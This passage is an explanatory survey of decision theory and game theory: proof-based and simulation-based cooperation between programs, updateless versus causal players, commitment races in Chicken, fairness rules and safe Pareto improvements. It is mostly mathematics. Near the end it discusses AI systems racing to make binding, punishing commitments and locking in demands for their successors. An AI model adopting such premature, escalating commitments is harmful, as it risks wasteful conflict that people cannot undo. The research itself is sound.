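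Such self-referential arguments are easy to get wrong. Duclaux and colleagues fixed one specific proof system, checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and found an error in the work of Critch and colleagues. The error concerns DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other player's defection. Critch and colleagues had said that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but it defects against everyone when its search limit is large enough. If DIMCID found a proof of "if I cooperate, you defect", it would defect. "I cooperate" would then be false, and in logic a conditional whose first half is false counts as true. The conditional is therefore self-fulfilling in the same way as P, so by Löb's theorem DIMCID can prove it no matter what its opponent does. The same mechanism produces cooperation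 between copies of DupocBot.

They also settled what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof in their system into another valid proof of the same length. So the two programs must do opposite things. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. It gets 5, and CupodBot gets 0. The correction also resolves another open question, showing that DupocBot and DIMCID both defect when they play each other.

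Other cases remain open because a program may need to prove that another program's search for a proof will fail. PrudentBot is meant to be less generous than DupocBot, which cooperates even with programs that would cooperate with anyone. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. If the opponent also searches for proofs, PrudentBot must prove that the opponent's search would find nothing, and nobody knows whether a short enough proof of this exists. Duclaux and colleagues trace this to an unsolved problem about how long a system's proof must be to show that the system contains no short contradictions. Depending on the answer, two copies of PrudentBot with the same search limit either both cooperate or both defect.

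### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also simulate the other program. Under the simplest rule, it simulates how its opponent would play against it, then copies that move. But if both programs do this, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, and neither finishes. Caspar Oesterheld published a fix in 2019 in which the program skips the simulation and cooperates with some small probability ε.

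With ε at 0.01, the chain of simulations stops after about 100 steps on average. The innermost program cooperates, the next one copies it, and so on up to the real players, who get 3 each. If a program always defects, its opponent cooperates only 1% of the time, so the defector averages 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04. Unlike CliqueBot, this program cooperates with any program that cooperates with it, even if their code differs. It also doesn't need long searches for proofs.

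*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies a variant in which the players watch a simulation together before they act. The players themselves are programs, and only the real players' actions determine the payoffs. If the real players watch one simulation of themselves and the simulated players have nothing to watch, the real players still defect, because they know from having watched a simulation that they are real and that nobody will react to what they do next.

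Now suppose the simulated players also watch a simulation before acting, the players in that simulation watch another, and so on. Each time the device is due to start a simulation, there is a 1% chance that it doesn't, which ends the chain. A player may see no simulations, seven nested ones, or two hundred, but in every case the player could be real or simulated.

The paper proves that this one-shot game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one. Let p be the chance of refusal, and let u(n) be a player's payoff from the acts that the players choose after seeing n simulations. The real players see exactly n simulations with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected payoff is

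Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ · u(n), summed over n = 0, 1, 2, …

Apart from the constant factor p, this is the payoff of a repeated game with discount factor δ = 1 − p. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and each simulation a player has watched corresponds to an earlier round it remembers.

All results for repeated games therefore apply here too. A player using grim trigger cooperates unless a simulation shows the other player defecting. Grim trigger is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma if δ is at least 1/2, so it is an equilibrium here if p, the chance of refusal, is at most 1/2. Cooperating also makes sense to a player in the middle of the game. If p is 1%, the player has a 1% chance of being real and getting 5 by defecting. Otherwise it is in a simulation, and its defection will lead the real players to defect and get 1 each. Its expected payoff is therefore 1.04 from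 defecting, compared with 3 from cooperating.

A causal player can accept this argument, just as it could accept Neal's reason for taking one box when the chooser might be a simulation. But the argument requires the simulated player to care about the real player's payoff instead of its own, as Kovarik and colleagues assume. It also requires that the chain have no known maximum length. If the device could run at most 200 nested simulations, players who saw 200 would know they were real and would defect, and by backward induction all the others would defect too.

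The bad equilibria also carry over. Kovarik and colleagues note that one player could use grim trigger to extort the other, for example by demanding that the other accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

### When the players have secrets

A player's code may not reveal everything the player knows, even to someone who reads it. DiGiovanni and Clifton take an example from work on the causes of war. One country proposes a division of some territory to another, and they fight if the second country refuses. Only the second country knows how strong its army is.

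Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 in a war, whoever wins. A strong second country would win with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3, so a strong one refuses any share below 0.6 and a weak one refuses any share below 0.2. If the first country thinks there is a 20% chance that the second is strong, it does best to offer 0.2. That offer gives it 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while an offer of 0.6 would leave it with 0.4. If the second country is strong, it refuses the offer of 0.2, and the war destroys 0.2 that the two could have divided.

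The strong country might want to prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but in the example they would also learn about a weak point in its defences, which the first country could then attack. If the expected damage is greater than what the strong country would gain by avoiding war, it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

DiGiovanni and Clifton give the players commitment devices that can also make disclosure conditional. The second country's device reveals its strength only if the first country's device commits it to an agreed division and no surprise attack. If either country submits a different device, the other's device discloses nothing and carries out a punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible payoffs that give each player, whatever her private information, at least what she could expect under the worst punishment. These payoffs include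 every efficient outcome, so the countries can always avoid the wasteful war.

A player who deviates must not receive the information, because she could use it to soften the punishment. The theorem also requires disclosures to be verifiable, so that a weak country can't pretend to be strong. The devices in the theorem recognise only one another, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also use Oesterheld's method to build programs that come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium without requiring identical code.

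### What the other player can see

All these arrangements depend on the information one program has about the other. Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only probabilities over which program they are facing. They prove that if each player can always switch to a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the opponent, the equilibria in which nobody randomises have exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

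They then measured how much information is enough, using eight programs and a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity). Each program cooperates only if it is confident enough that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. When the required confidence was 80% and the information came from the programs' behaviour, every equilibrium at 0.47 was mutual defection, but full cooperation became possible at 0.48. Programs that required certainty needed full information to cooperate.

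Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. With full information, every population of the eight programs that they tried ended up fully cooperative. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. Natural selection therefore seems to favour cooperation when programs can read each other, at least among the programs they chose.

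### Causal players in disguise

The theorem about indistinguishable programs assumes that one player can change her program while the other's stays the same. This assumption doesn't hold for updateless players who know that they reason alike, because when one of them considers defecting, it has to suppose that the others would defect too. They can therefore cooperate without reading each other's programs, as the two copies did. But players who look like them and reason differently can exploit them.

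In Dai's "2TDT-1CDT" puzzle, two players follow timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, and a third follows causal decision theory. TDT leads to the same choice here as an updateless theory. Two of the three players, chosen at random, play a single prisoner's dilemma without knowing whom they face. A TDT player is equally likely to meet the other TDT player or the causal player, who defects. If the TDT players cooperate, each averages ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, and if they defect, each gets 1, so they cooperate. The causal player always meets one of them and gets 5.

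In a large population, let e be the share of causal players. If the updateless players cooperate, the average payoffs are

updateless: 3(1 − e)

causal: 5(1 − e) + e = 5 − 4e

If the updateless players defect, everyone gets 1. If they cooperate, they each get 3(1 − e), so cooperation is the better common policy for them when e is below 2/3. Throughout this range, the causal players get 2 − e more than the cooperating updateless players.

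The updateless players can do slightly better by randomising. Suppose each cooperates with probability p, using its own coin. Its average payoff is

(1 − e)(1 + 3p − p²) + e(1 − p)

where the first term comes from meeting other updateless players and the second from meeting causal ones. Reducing p slightly from 1, by an amount x, costs about x in meetings with updateless players and gains x in meetings with causal players. Full cooperation is therefore best only if e is at most 1/2. Above that, the best p falls steadily and reaches zero when e is 3/4. So with randomising, the updateless players still cooperate some of the time at shares between 2/3 and 3/4, where a choice between always cooperating and always defecting would have led them to defect.

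| Share of causal players | Best chance of cooperating | Updateless player's payoff | Causal player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2.70 | 4.60 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 60% | 0.75 | 1.23 | 2.20 |
| 70% | 0.33 | 1.03 | 1.40 |
| 75% or more | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If players with higher payoffs have more successors, the share of causal players rises from any starting point below 75%. As it approaches 75%, the updateless players stop cooperating and the two kinds do equally well. By then almost everyone gets only 1, although players in an entirely updateless population would get 3 each. Selection destroys cooperation here because the causal players benefit from it and the updateless players cannot exclude them. Among Duclaux and colleagues' readable programs, a defector could not exploit DupocBot this way.

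### Who wins?

Defenders of updateless choice often argue that its followers end up richer. *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* (Yudkowsky, 2016) discusses Dai's puzzle as a possible counterexample. LDT, or logical decision theory, is Yudkowsky's name for the family that includes UDT and FDT. In his version of the puzzle, 99 LDT players and one causal player all play each other once. With the payoffs used here, each LDT player gets 98 × 3 = 294 and the causal player gets 99 × 5 = 495.

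One commenter objected that the LDT players aren't losing, since they would get much less if they defected. They would indeed get only 99 each, but the objection concerns which policy is best for them rather than which kind of player it would be better to be.

Yudkowsky's first reply is that the causal player succeeds because it differs from the other players, not because it reasons causally. A player following LDT-Prime, a slight variant of LDT whose choices are not tied to those of the other 99, would also defect and get 495, and it would still do better than a causal player in Newcomb's problem. A program that always defects without any reasoning would do just as well in the tournament. This weakens the case for causal theory, but it also means that being updateless is a disadvantage when most other players are updateless in exactly the same way.

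Only a minority can gain by reasoning differently from the rest of the population. Suppose there are no causal players, and a share g of the population reasons separately from the rest, who always cooperate. If this group defects, its members average g + 5(1 − g) = 5 − 4g, which exceeds the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation only if g is below 1/2. But if every small group defects for this reason, their choices are no longer separate, because they all follow the same reasoning.

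His second reply is that the tournament is unfair because the LDT player faces 98 opponents that will mirror its choice, while the causal player faces opponents that won't. He compares this to a case in which a $20 bill is lying in the street, and Omega bombed an orphanage two days earlier if the LDT algorithm's output is to pick up such a bill. The LDT player leaves the money, and the causal player takes it and remarks that Omega has already gone. A causal theorist would consider the bill case a fair test because the same act now has the same effects for both players. A defender of LDT would say that Omega penalizes only one algorithm's choice.

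The comparison is less convincing for the tournament, where nobody singled out LDT for a penalty. LDT players lose out there because there are many of them. Yudkowsky concedes that the orphanage example, taken at face value, refutes the technical claim that LDT does well on strictly more problems than causal theory if causal theorists decide which problems are fair. He also concedes that the tournament seems natural or realistic. Dai drew no firm conclusion. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists the puzzle among major problems that still have no definitive solution.

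The meaning of "win" also affects what updateless players should do. Suppose 10% of players are causal, and everyone has a test that identifies an opponent's kind correctly 80% of the time. If the updateless players ignore the test and always cooperate, they average 2.70 and the causal players average 4.60. If they cooperate only with players the test identifies as updateless, they average 2.56, because they sometimes defect against each other by mistake, but the causal players' average falls to 1.72. An updateless player that cares only about its payoff in this game ignores the test. If relative success determines how many players of each kind there will be later, and the player cares about those numbers, it uses the test and accepts a slightly lower payoff.

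The updateless players might also try to prevent causal ones from appearing. In the group of three, suppose that a designer submits the third player after thinking about how the other two will respond. If they will cooperate in any case, she submits a causal player and it gets 5. If they can read her program and their policy is to defect whenever it is causal, a causal player would get only 1, so she submits an updateless one and all three cooperate for 3 each. This policy is a deterrent, like Alice's threat of revenge. Carrying it out against a designer who ignored it would leave each of the two with 1 instead of 1.5. It can't deter a causal player that appears through random mutation, because mutations don't respond to incentives. The designer could also make it backfire by committing to a causal player before the other two settle on their policy.

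### Similarity as evidence

The calculations for updateless players assume that they know which others will choose as they do. Without shared code, a player has to estimate this. Suppose it gives probability s to the other player being similar enough to make the same choice, and thinks that a dissimilar player cooperates with probability q regardless. Cooperating is better if

3s − 1 − (1 − s)q > 0

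If dissimilar players always defect, cooperating does better than defecting only when s is above 1/3, meaning the causal share is below 2/3. If they always cooperate, s must be above 1/2, because defecting gains 2 against a player who cooperates but only 1 against a player who defects.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to repeated games. Its agents predict both their own actions and their observations, and they treat their actions as evidence about what similar players will do. An agent can therefore cooperate if it expects better results after cooperating than after defecting. This requires only ordinary conditional probabilities, so it avoids FDT's difficulty with counterpossibles.

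Repetition lets such an agent check how similar the other player is. Suppose it starts with s at 1/2 and thinks that a dissimilar player chooses at random. It cooperates, since s is above the required 3/7. If the other player cooperates too, s rises to 2/3, and after three matching rounds it is 8/9. If the other player ever defects while the agent cooperates, s falls to zero and the agent defects from then on. This looks like grim trigger, but the agent isn't relying on the threat of future punishment. It would still cooperate in a round that everyone knew was the last, where backward induction would lead a causal player to defect.

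This is still evidential reasoning, so it no longer favours cooperation once a player knows what the other did. After Gauthier's early farmer has received his neighbour's help, returning it would give him no new evidence about what the neighbour did, however similar the two are, so he doesn't return it. Two updateless farmers who can predict each other would help each other in turn.

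## Chicken: when both players try to commit first

The two updateless farmers do well by following the same policy, because each gains from the other's reliability. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Committing to go straight helps a driver only if the other hasn't made the same commitment.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
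|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Go straight | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

A driver's best response is to go straight if the other swerves and to swerve if the other goes straight. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and a third in which each goes straight with probability 2/13 and gets an average payoff of about 2.69. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window can count on a payoff of 5. This commitment gains him 4 if he would otherwise have been the one to swerve, about 2.3 if both would have randomised, and nothing if the other driver was going to swerve anyway.

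### Committing without looking

Throwing out the wheel is riskier if the other driver may already have done the same. Let q be the chance that he has. Suppose that an uncommitted driver always gives way to a committed one, and that two uncommitted drivers both swerve. The average payoffs are then

commit blind: 5(1 − q) − 10q = 5 − 15q

stay responsive: 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q

Committing is better if q is below 2/13, or about 15%.

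If each driver puts the probability q that the other will commit at 10%, each expects 3.5 from committing and 2.8 from waiting, so both commit and get −10. Each calculates correctly but underestimates the chance that the other will commit. Two drivers with accurate beliefs could each commit with probability 2/13, as in the randomised equilibrium, and would then crash about once in 42 games.

A worse crash makes blind commitment less attractive. If each driver lost 1,000 in a crash, q would have to be below about 1 in 500 to justify it. But a driver who expects the higher stakes to frighten her opponent will also lower her estimate of q, so they don't reliably prevent a crash.

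### Bullies and cowards

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that many agents would face this temptation. He uses "consequentialist" narrowly, to mean an agent that looks only at the expected consequences of its choices and doesn't care whether someone created its present options by mistreating it. Kokotajlo calls such an agent both a bully and a coward, because it threatens anyone who seems likely to give in and gives in to credible threats itself. When two of them meet, each gains by committing before the other does.

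Repetition can restrain bullies. Suppose the drivers play every round, and one of them always goes straight until the other resists. Resisting costs her 11, since she gets −10 instead of 1. If both swerve from then on, she gains 2 in every later round, so resistance is worthwhile if

11 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ)

or if the discount factor δ is at least 11/13, about 0.85. If a crash cost 1,000, δ would have to be at least 0.998. This fits Kokotajlo's view that a child may refuse to hand over lunch money for fear of inviting more bullying, while reputation counts for less when a single fight would be ruinous.

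### What "first" means

In a commitment race, "first" refers to the order in which players learn about each other, as with Gauthier's early farmer, who led while acting last. Suppose Alice throws out her wheel on Monday and Bob throws out his on Tuesday, before he has heard about hers. Her commitment couldn't influence his, so they crash. But if Alice can predict on Monday that Bob will throw out his wheel on Friday whatever happens, Bob is the leader.

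A player can therefore lose the lead just by thinking about her opponent. Suppose Alice predicts Bob perfectly and always makes the best response. If he knows this, he goes straight and she swerves, so she gets 1 and he gets 5. She doesn't need to observe him for this to happen. Simulating him, or just working out what someone in his place has reason to do, may be enough.

If a player commits before thinking about her opponent, he can't exploit her predictions. But he has the same incentive to commit early, so both are under pressure to commit while they know little about each other. Kokotajlo accepts that they also have reason to learn more before doing anything drastic, but he claims the race will make them commit much sooner than would otherwise be best.

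A commenter objected that players can refuse to look. If Bob wears a blindfold, Alice can't influence him by throwing out her wheel, so she has no reason to do it. But if she can see the blindfold, Bob has himself committed to not reacting to anything she does. Each driver may then want to be the first to put on a blindfold.

### Updateless players in the race

Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a whole set of commitments at once. Demski has described UDT as wanting "to move first in every game" while also wanting to know how everyone else will react. Two such agents can't both get what they want. Each has to examine the other to learn how it will react, but wants to decide how to use what it learns before looking.

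Learning more does an updateless agent no harm once it has a policy, because it still acts as the policy requires, but choosing the policy is difficult. Suppose an updateless driver assigns prior probability q to her opponent going straight regardless, and the remaining probability to his being an opportunist, who commits to going straight only if he foresees that she will give way. If her policy is to give way to committed opponents, opportunists commit and she gets 1 from everyone. If her policy is always to go straight, opportunists swerve and she averages 5 − 15q, which is better if q is below 4/15, or about 27%. This threshold is higher than 2/13 because a driver who gives way to committed opponents no longer gets 3 from uncommitted ones.

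An updateless driver whose prior puts q at 20% goes straight even when she can see that the other car has no steering wheel. If two updateless drivers meet, the result depends on their priors.

| | Second driver's q is above 4/15 | Second driver's q is below 4/15 |
|---|---|---|
| First driver's q is above 4/15 | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| First driver's q is below 4/15 | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

This is Chicken again, with priors in place of acts, but the drivers don't choose their priors. Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on such problems, therefore argues that the outcome depends heavily on what agents happened to believe early on. He thinks it unlikely that most superintelligent AI systems would settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily. He also suggests that agents which keep updating might survive longer because they don't stake everything on a prior, although bullies might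 take much of what they have.

### Two ideas of fairness

Players who only want to protect themselves from bullies can also end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about commitment races and then bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than one's share under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains from an agreement. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could hope to gain.

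Suppose Alice and Bob can divide $100 if they agree, and otherwise get nothing. Alice values every dollar equally, but Bob has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice $66.67 and Bob $33.33, which is two-thirds of the most each could use. If Alice has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Bob to the Nash solution, their claims add up to $116.67. Each claims only what a well-known theory of bargaining allows, but both get nothing, and they do even worse if they have also promised to punish each other.

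Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes agents to commit before they are wise enough to do so well, so even an agent able to make such commitments may not foresee the problem. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and was later glad that he had had no way to bind himself. He is unsure how serious the problem will be.

### Refusing unfair offers

Yudkowsky answers that races to commit arise only among agents who respond foolishly to anyone who seems committed. A capable agent wouldn't let an opponent profit by committing first. He illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which two players can split $10. In one version, one player demands a share and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. A player who decides case by case would rather have $1 than nothing, so an opponent who foresees this demands $9.

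Yudkowsky considers $5 fair and would accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander then averages slightly less than $5 (5/6 × $6), so he would have done better to ask for $5. More generally, Yudkowsky would accept a demand for d dollars, where d is above 5, with a probability just below 5/d.

| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Demander's average | Other player's average |
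|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5 | $5 |
| $6 | just under 83% | just under $5 | about $3.33 |
| $8 | just under 63% | just under $5 | about $1.25 |
| $9 | just under 56% | just under $5 | about $0.56 |

Committing earlier doesn't help the demander, because his chance of acceptance depends only on how much he demands. Refusing every unfair demand would also deter him, but the refuser would lose more whenever someone made an unfair demand anyway.

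The same policy works in Chicken. Suppose a driver wants to keep anyone from averaging more than 3 by committing against her. If she goes straight against a committed opponent with probability x, he averages 5(1 − x) − 10x, which is below 3 if x is above 2/15. So she needs to crash into committed opponents slightly more than 13% of the time. She then averages about −0.47 against them, instead of the 1 she would get by always giving way.

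Whether the cost is worth paying depends again on her prior. Opportunists now have no reason to commit against her, so they swerve and she gets 3. If a share u of her opponents will go straight regardless, she averages

3(1 − u) − 0.47u ≈ 3 − 3.47u

which is better than always giving way if u is below about 58%. But always going straight is better still if u is below about 17%. A driver who expects to meet mostly opportunists is therefore still tempted to bully them, and the race ends only if enough of her opponents are also willing to refuse.

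As with blackmail, refusing requires a policy, because in a single meeting a player who decides case by case gives in to any demand that leaves her something. In 1984, Derek Parfit described a case in which such a policy is fatal. A man controls the only other person on an island by threatening to blow it up. The second man makes himself into someone who ignores threats. Neither can deceive the other about what he is like, so this should end his servitude. But the first man forgets about the change and repeats his threat to get a coconut. The second man refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it.

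### When the players disagree about what is fair

A method for dealing with exploiters should also work with an honest opponent who has a different standard of fairness. Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* uses a four-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, each player gets a total of 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

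Suppose Alice thinks 12 each is fair. Bob thinks he deserves more, and proposes that they toss a coin to decide whether he may defect in one of the rounds while she cooperates. He would then average 13 and she 10.5. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than under the bargain one considers fair. An outcome of 10 for Alice and 11 for Bob meets this condition under both standards. Both do better than if both had defected in every round, but Bob gets less than the 12 he would have got by accepting Alice's standard, so he doesn't gain by claiming more.

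A commenter proposed a less wasteful compromise, in which each player gets what the other considers fair for that player. Alice would get 10.5 and Bob 12. Neither could exploit the other, but Bob would get 12 whether he kept his own standard or adopted hers, so he would have no reason to moderate his standard, whereas the additional loss under Yudkowsky's rule gives him one. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises and generalises this approach by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

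These policies deter only if the other side's demands respond to them. Suppose that in the ultimatum game Bob commits to demanding $6 before considering how Alice would react. They then lose the whole $10 in about one meeting in six, and Alice averages $3.33 instead of $4. Bob could also copy her method and refuse to deal with anyone whose idea of fairness differs from his, to push others towards it. Yudkowsky would keep refusing such an opponent, but critics pointed out that this costs the refuser money too, and asked why most capable agents would share his view of which incentives to create.

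Dai, who has worked on the problem on and off since 2009, wrote that he didn't know how to generalise Yudkowsky's policy for one game into a decision theory. Yudkowsky conceded that he was describing properties a solution should have but had no derivation from first principles.

### Commitments with a delay

Under a proposal called the boomerang protocol, each driver's commitment would remain tentative for a fixed period, such as a minute. Before the period ends, the driver files a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and reveals it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early may cancel the commitment, so a driver can't gain by leaking the decision. Only the driver who committed second can make her decision depend on the other's.

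Suppose Bob commits to going straight, and a second later Alice does the same without having seen his commitment. Alice can now file a decision to withdraw her commitment unless Bob withdraws his. This prevents a crash whatever Bob does, and the player who keeps the commitment gets 5 while the one who withdraws gets 1. Bob does better to keep his commitment if he thinks Alice is more than 11/15 (about 73%) likely to file this conditional decision. She could still keep hers unconditionally and hope that he backs down, but both now know who committed first, and both expect the second player to give way.

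Another rule lets the first player make his decision depend on a later offer. In the proposal's example, if one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 10 and the second loses 20 because he damages his car. The driver who committed second offers to stop if the other also stops, to declare publicly that the other is braver, and to pay 1. The first driver then gets 11 instead of 10, and the second loses only 1 instead of 20.

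The protocol needs a system that records the order of commitments and that everyone accepts. Binding commitments must also be hard to make anywhere else, which the proposal identifies as the most difficult requirement. A player could get around the rules by giving a trusted agent the sealed decision and announcing its contents. When the protocol works, it confines the race to the beginning and usually prevents a crash, but the result isn't fair because the faster player still gets the better outcome.

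### An agreed rule for scoring outcomes

The players might instead agree on a rule for scoring joint policies, which assign an act to each player, and then follow the highest-scoring one. In Chicken, they could toss a fair coin to decide who goes straight and who swerves. Each player then averages 3, and neither gains by disobeying, because the driver told to swerve would crash by going straight, and the driver told to go straight would get only 3 by swerving.

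The players need to agree on which rule to use as well as on having one. Adding the two payoffs doesn't settle which outcome to choose, since every outcome except the crash totals 6. Multiplying them favours both drivers swerving, which scores 9, over either driver going straight alone, which scores 5. If the players use different rules, they face the same problem as Alice and Bob with their $100. Each could then use its own rule to cap the other's payoff, as Yudkowsky suggests, but that again wastes part of what they could have shared.

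### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Players may struggle to agree on one if they have different expectations about what will happen without an agreement. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) consider someone who can decide whether Alice and Bob play Chicken or a trivial game that pays each $5. Which game is better generally depends on how they would play Chicken. With the payoffs used here, a guaranteed 5 each would be better however they would play, because no outcome of Chicken gives either player more. A guaranteed 3 each is better than a crash, but a driver who expects to win 5 will turn it down.

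In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements for players who have delegates play for them and can't put probabilities on what the delegates will do. Under such an improvement, everyone does at least as well as they would have done by default, whatever the default was. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise fight over territory. They can tell their delegates to accept a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning the territory as a war would, without the damage of fighting.

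A safe improvement has to raise payoffs without giving the players a reason to change how they play. In Chicken, an agreement to treat a crash as if both drivers had swerved would give them such a reason. Going straight would then earn 5 if the other driver swerved and 3 if not, while swerving would earn 3 or 1. Both would therefore go straight and get 3, and a driver who would otherwise have won 5 would be worse off.

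Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, do this with token games. The players write their acts on paper, reveal them at the same time, and carry out the outcome they agreed on in advance for that combination of acts. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that removing an act that is always worse than some other act doesn't affect how people play, and that people play two games the same way if the games differ only in the scale of each player's payoffs.

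Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments between the players. In their example, the second driver has a third option, conceding, which always gives the first driver 8 and herself 0. She would never choose it, because she gets at least 1 by swerving. But conceding gives the drivers a combined 8, compared with the 6 available otherwise, so they can agree to use it and share the extra 2. Under this agreement, each payoff v in Chicken becomes 0.5v + 2.5.

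| What the drivers write | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| First writes "straight", second writes "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First writes "swerve", second writes "straight" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both write "straight" | −10, −10 | −2.5, −2.5 |

(Their own version sets the crash at −9.) To produce the second row, for instance, the second driver concedes and the first gives her 3 of his 8. No payoff falls, and a driver still does best to choose "straight" if the other's chance of doing so is below 2/13. The drivers can therefore agree to the token game even if each is sure of winning. However, they produce the last row with a lottery in which they actually crash 11 times in 26.

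Plain Chicken has no third action to supply the extra payoff. Since every outcome except the crash already totals 6, payments can't make one driver better off without hurting the other, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this method can't produce a safe improvement. An outside investor makes one possible. If both drivers write "straight", they both swerve instead of crashing, get 3 each, and each pay the investor 13, which leaves them with −10 as before. The investor buys the right to these payments in advance. If he expects the drivers to randomise as in equilibrium, with a 4/169 probability that both write "straight", the right is worth 26 × 4/169, or about 0.62. Splitting that price raises each driver's average from 2.69 to exactly 3.

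This requires players who can turn any gain or loss into a payment, including the loss from a crash. They must also make no other commitments before the sale, which is a demanding condition in a commitment race, because they could otherwise raise the price by making a bad outcome more likely.

### Renegotiating a crash

Another approach starts from what the players would have done anyway. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's earlier paper proves that if both players can credibly reveal their default acts and jointly commit to actions that depend on them, a safe improvement exists whenever a wasteful outcome remains possible after they remove the acts they would never choose. Plain Chicken meets this condition because a crash is possible. But the players must reveal their defaults truthfully. If a driver knows two plans to go straight will lead to something better than a crash, she has more reason to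 claim she planned to go straight.

DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that can read each other's code. Conditional commitments don't prevent clashes by themselves, because each player may submit a stubborn program, believing the other will yield. They propose that each player add a renegotiation step. The two programs first compute what their original versions would do. If the result is wasteful and both propose the same improvement, they carry out that improvement. Otherwise they act as originally programmed.

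They prove that players will be willing to renegotiate at least far enough to guarantee each player the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one with no Pareto improvement. In Chicken, that payoff is 1, so each driver can get at least 1 instead of the −10 from a crash. Neither driver loses bargaining power by offering this much, because each would get 1 even in their worst efficient deal. The proof takes each player's beliefs about the other's program as given, and assumes that players are certain nobody will punish a program for being willing to renegotiate.

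But the guarantee may encourage more aggressive play. If a crash turns into 1 each, a driver gets 1 whether she swerves or not when the other goes straight, and gets more by going straight when the other swerves. Two drivers who design their original programs with this in mind may both choose "straight" and get 1 each, when they might otherwise have had 3.

### How often safe improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) test these methods on 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs, in which each player has three to nine acts. The table gives the share of games in which each method can produce a safe improvement.

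| Method | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Giving delegates different goals, as in the 2022 proposal | 6.4% |
| Token games | 9.0% |
| Token games in which players can destroy part of their own payoff | 10.6% |
| Token games with payments between players | 46.3% |

Payments make a large difference, but in 33% of all games they allow only one player to gain. In Chicken, for example, if the first driver gets 6 instead of 5 when he alone goes straight, payments make a safe improvement possible, but it helps only him. The investor scheme applies much more widely, to essentially every game in which the total payoff can vary, provided someone will pay a positive price. Random payoffs may not resemble those in real disputes, so these figures are better for comparing the methods than for predicting how often they would help.

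Players may also have several safe improvements to choose from. In about 8% of the games with payments, both players can gain but they prefer different improvements. They then have to bargain over which one to use, although if they fail to agree, they only return to the original game.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues that safe Pareto improvements could make conflict between AI systems less damaging without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement about fairness. But it warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might first lock in commitments that rule such improvements out. Suppose two systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can see the other's commitment. The successors can replace the resulting conflict with a better outcome only if both commitments allow it.

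## Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi: which information to ignore

In a commitment race, a player can lose the advantage of committing first by thinking about her opponent. Thinking can also change an agent's mind in counterfactual mugging if Omega uses a fact of arithmetic instead of a coin. Suppose Omega looks up the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000, but only to an agent that would have paid had the digit been even. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit gives each parity a probability of 1/2, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as with a coin.

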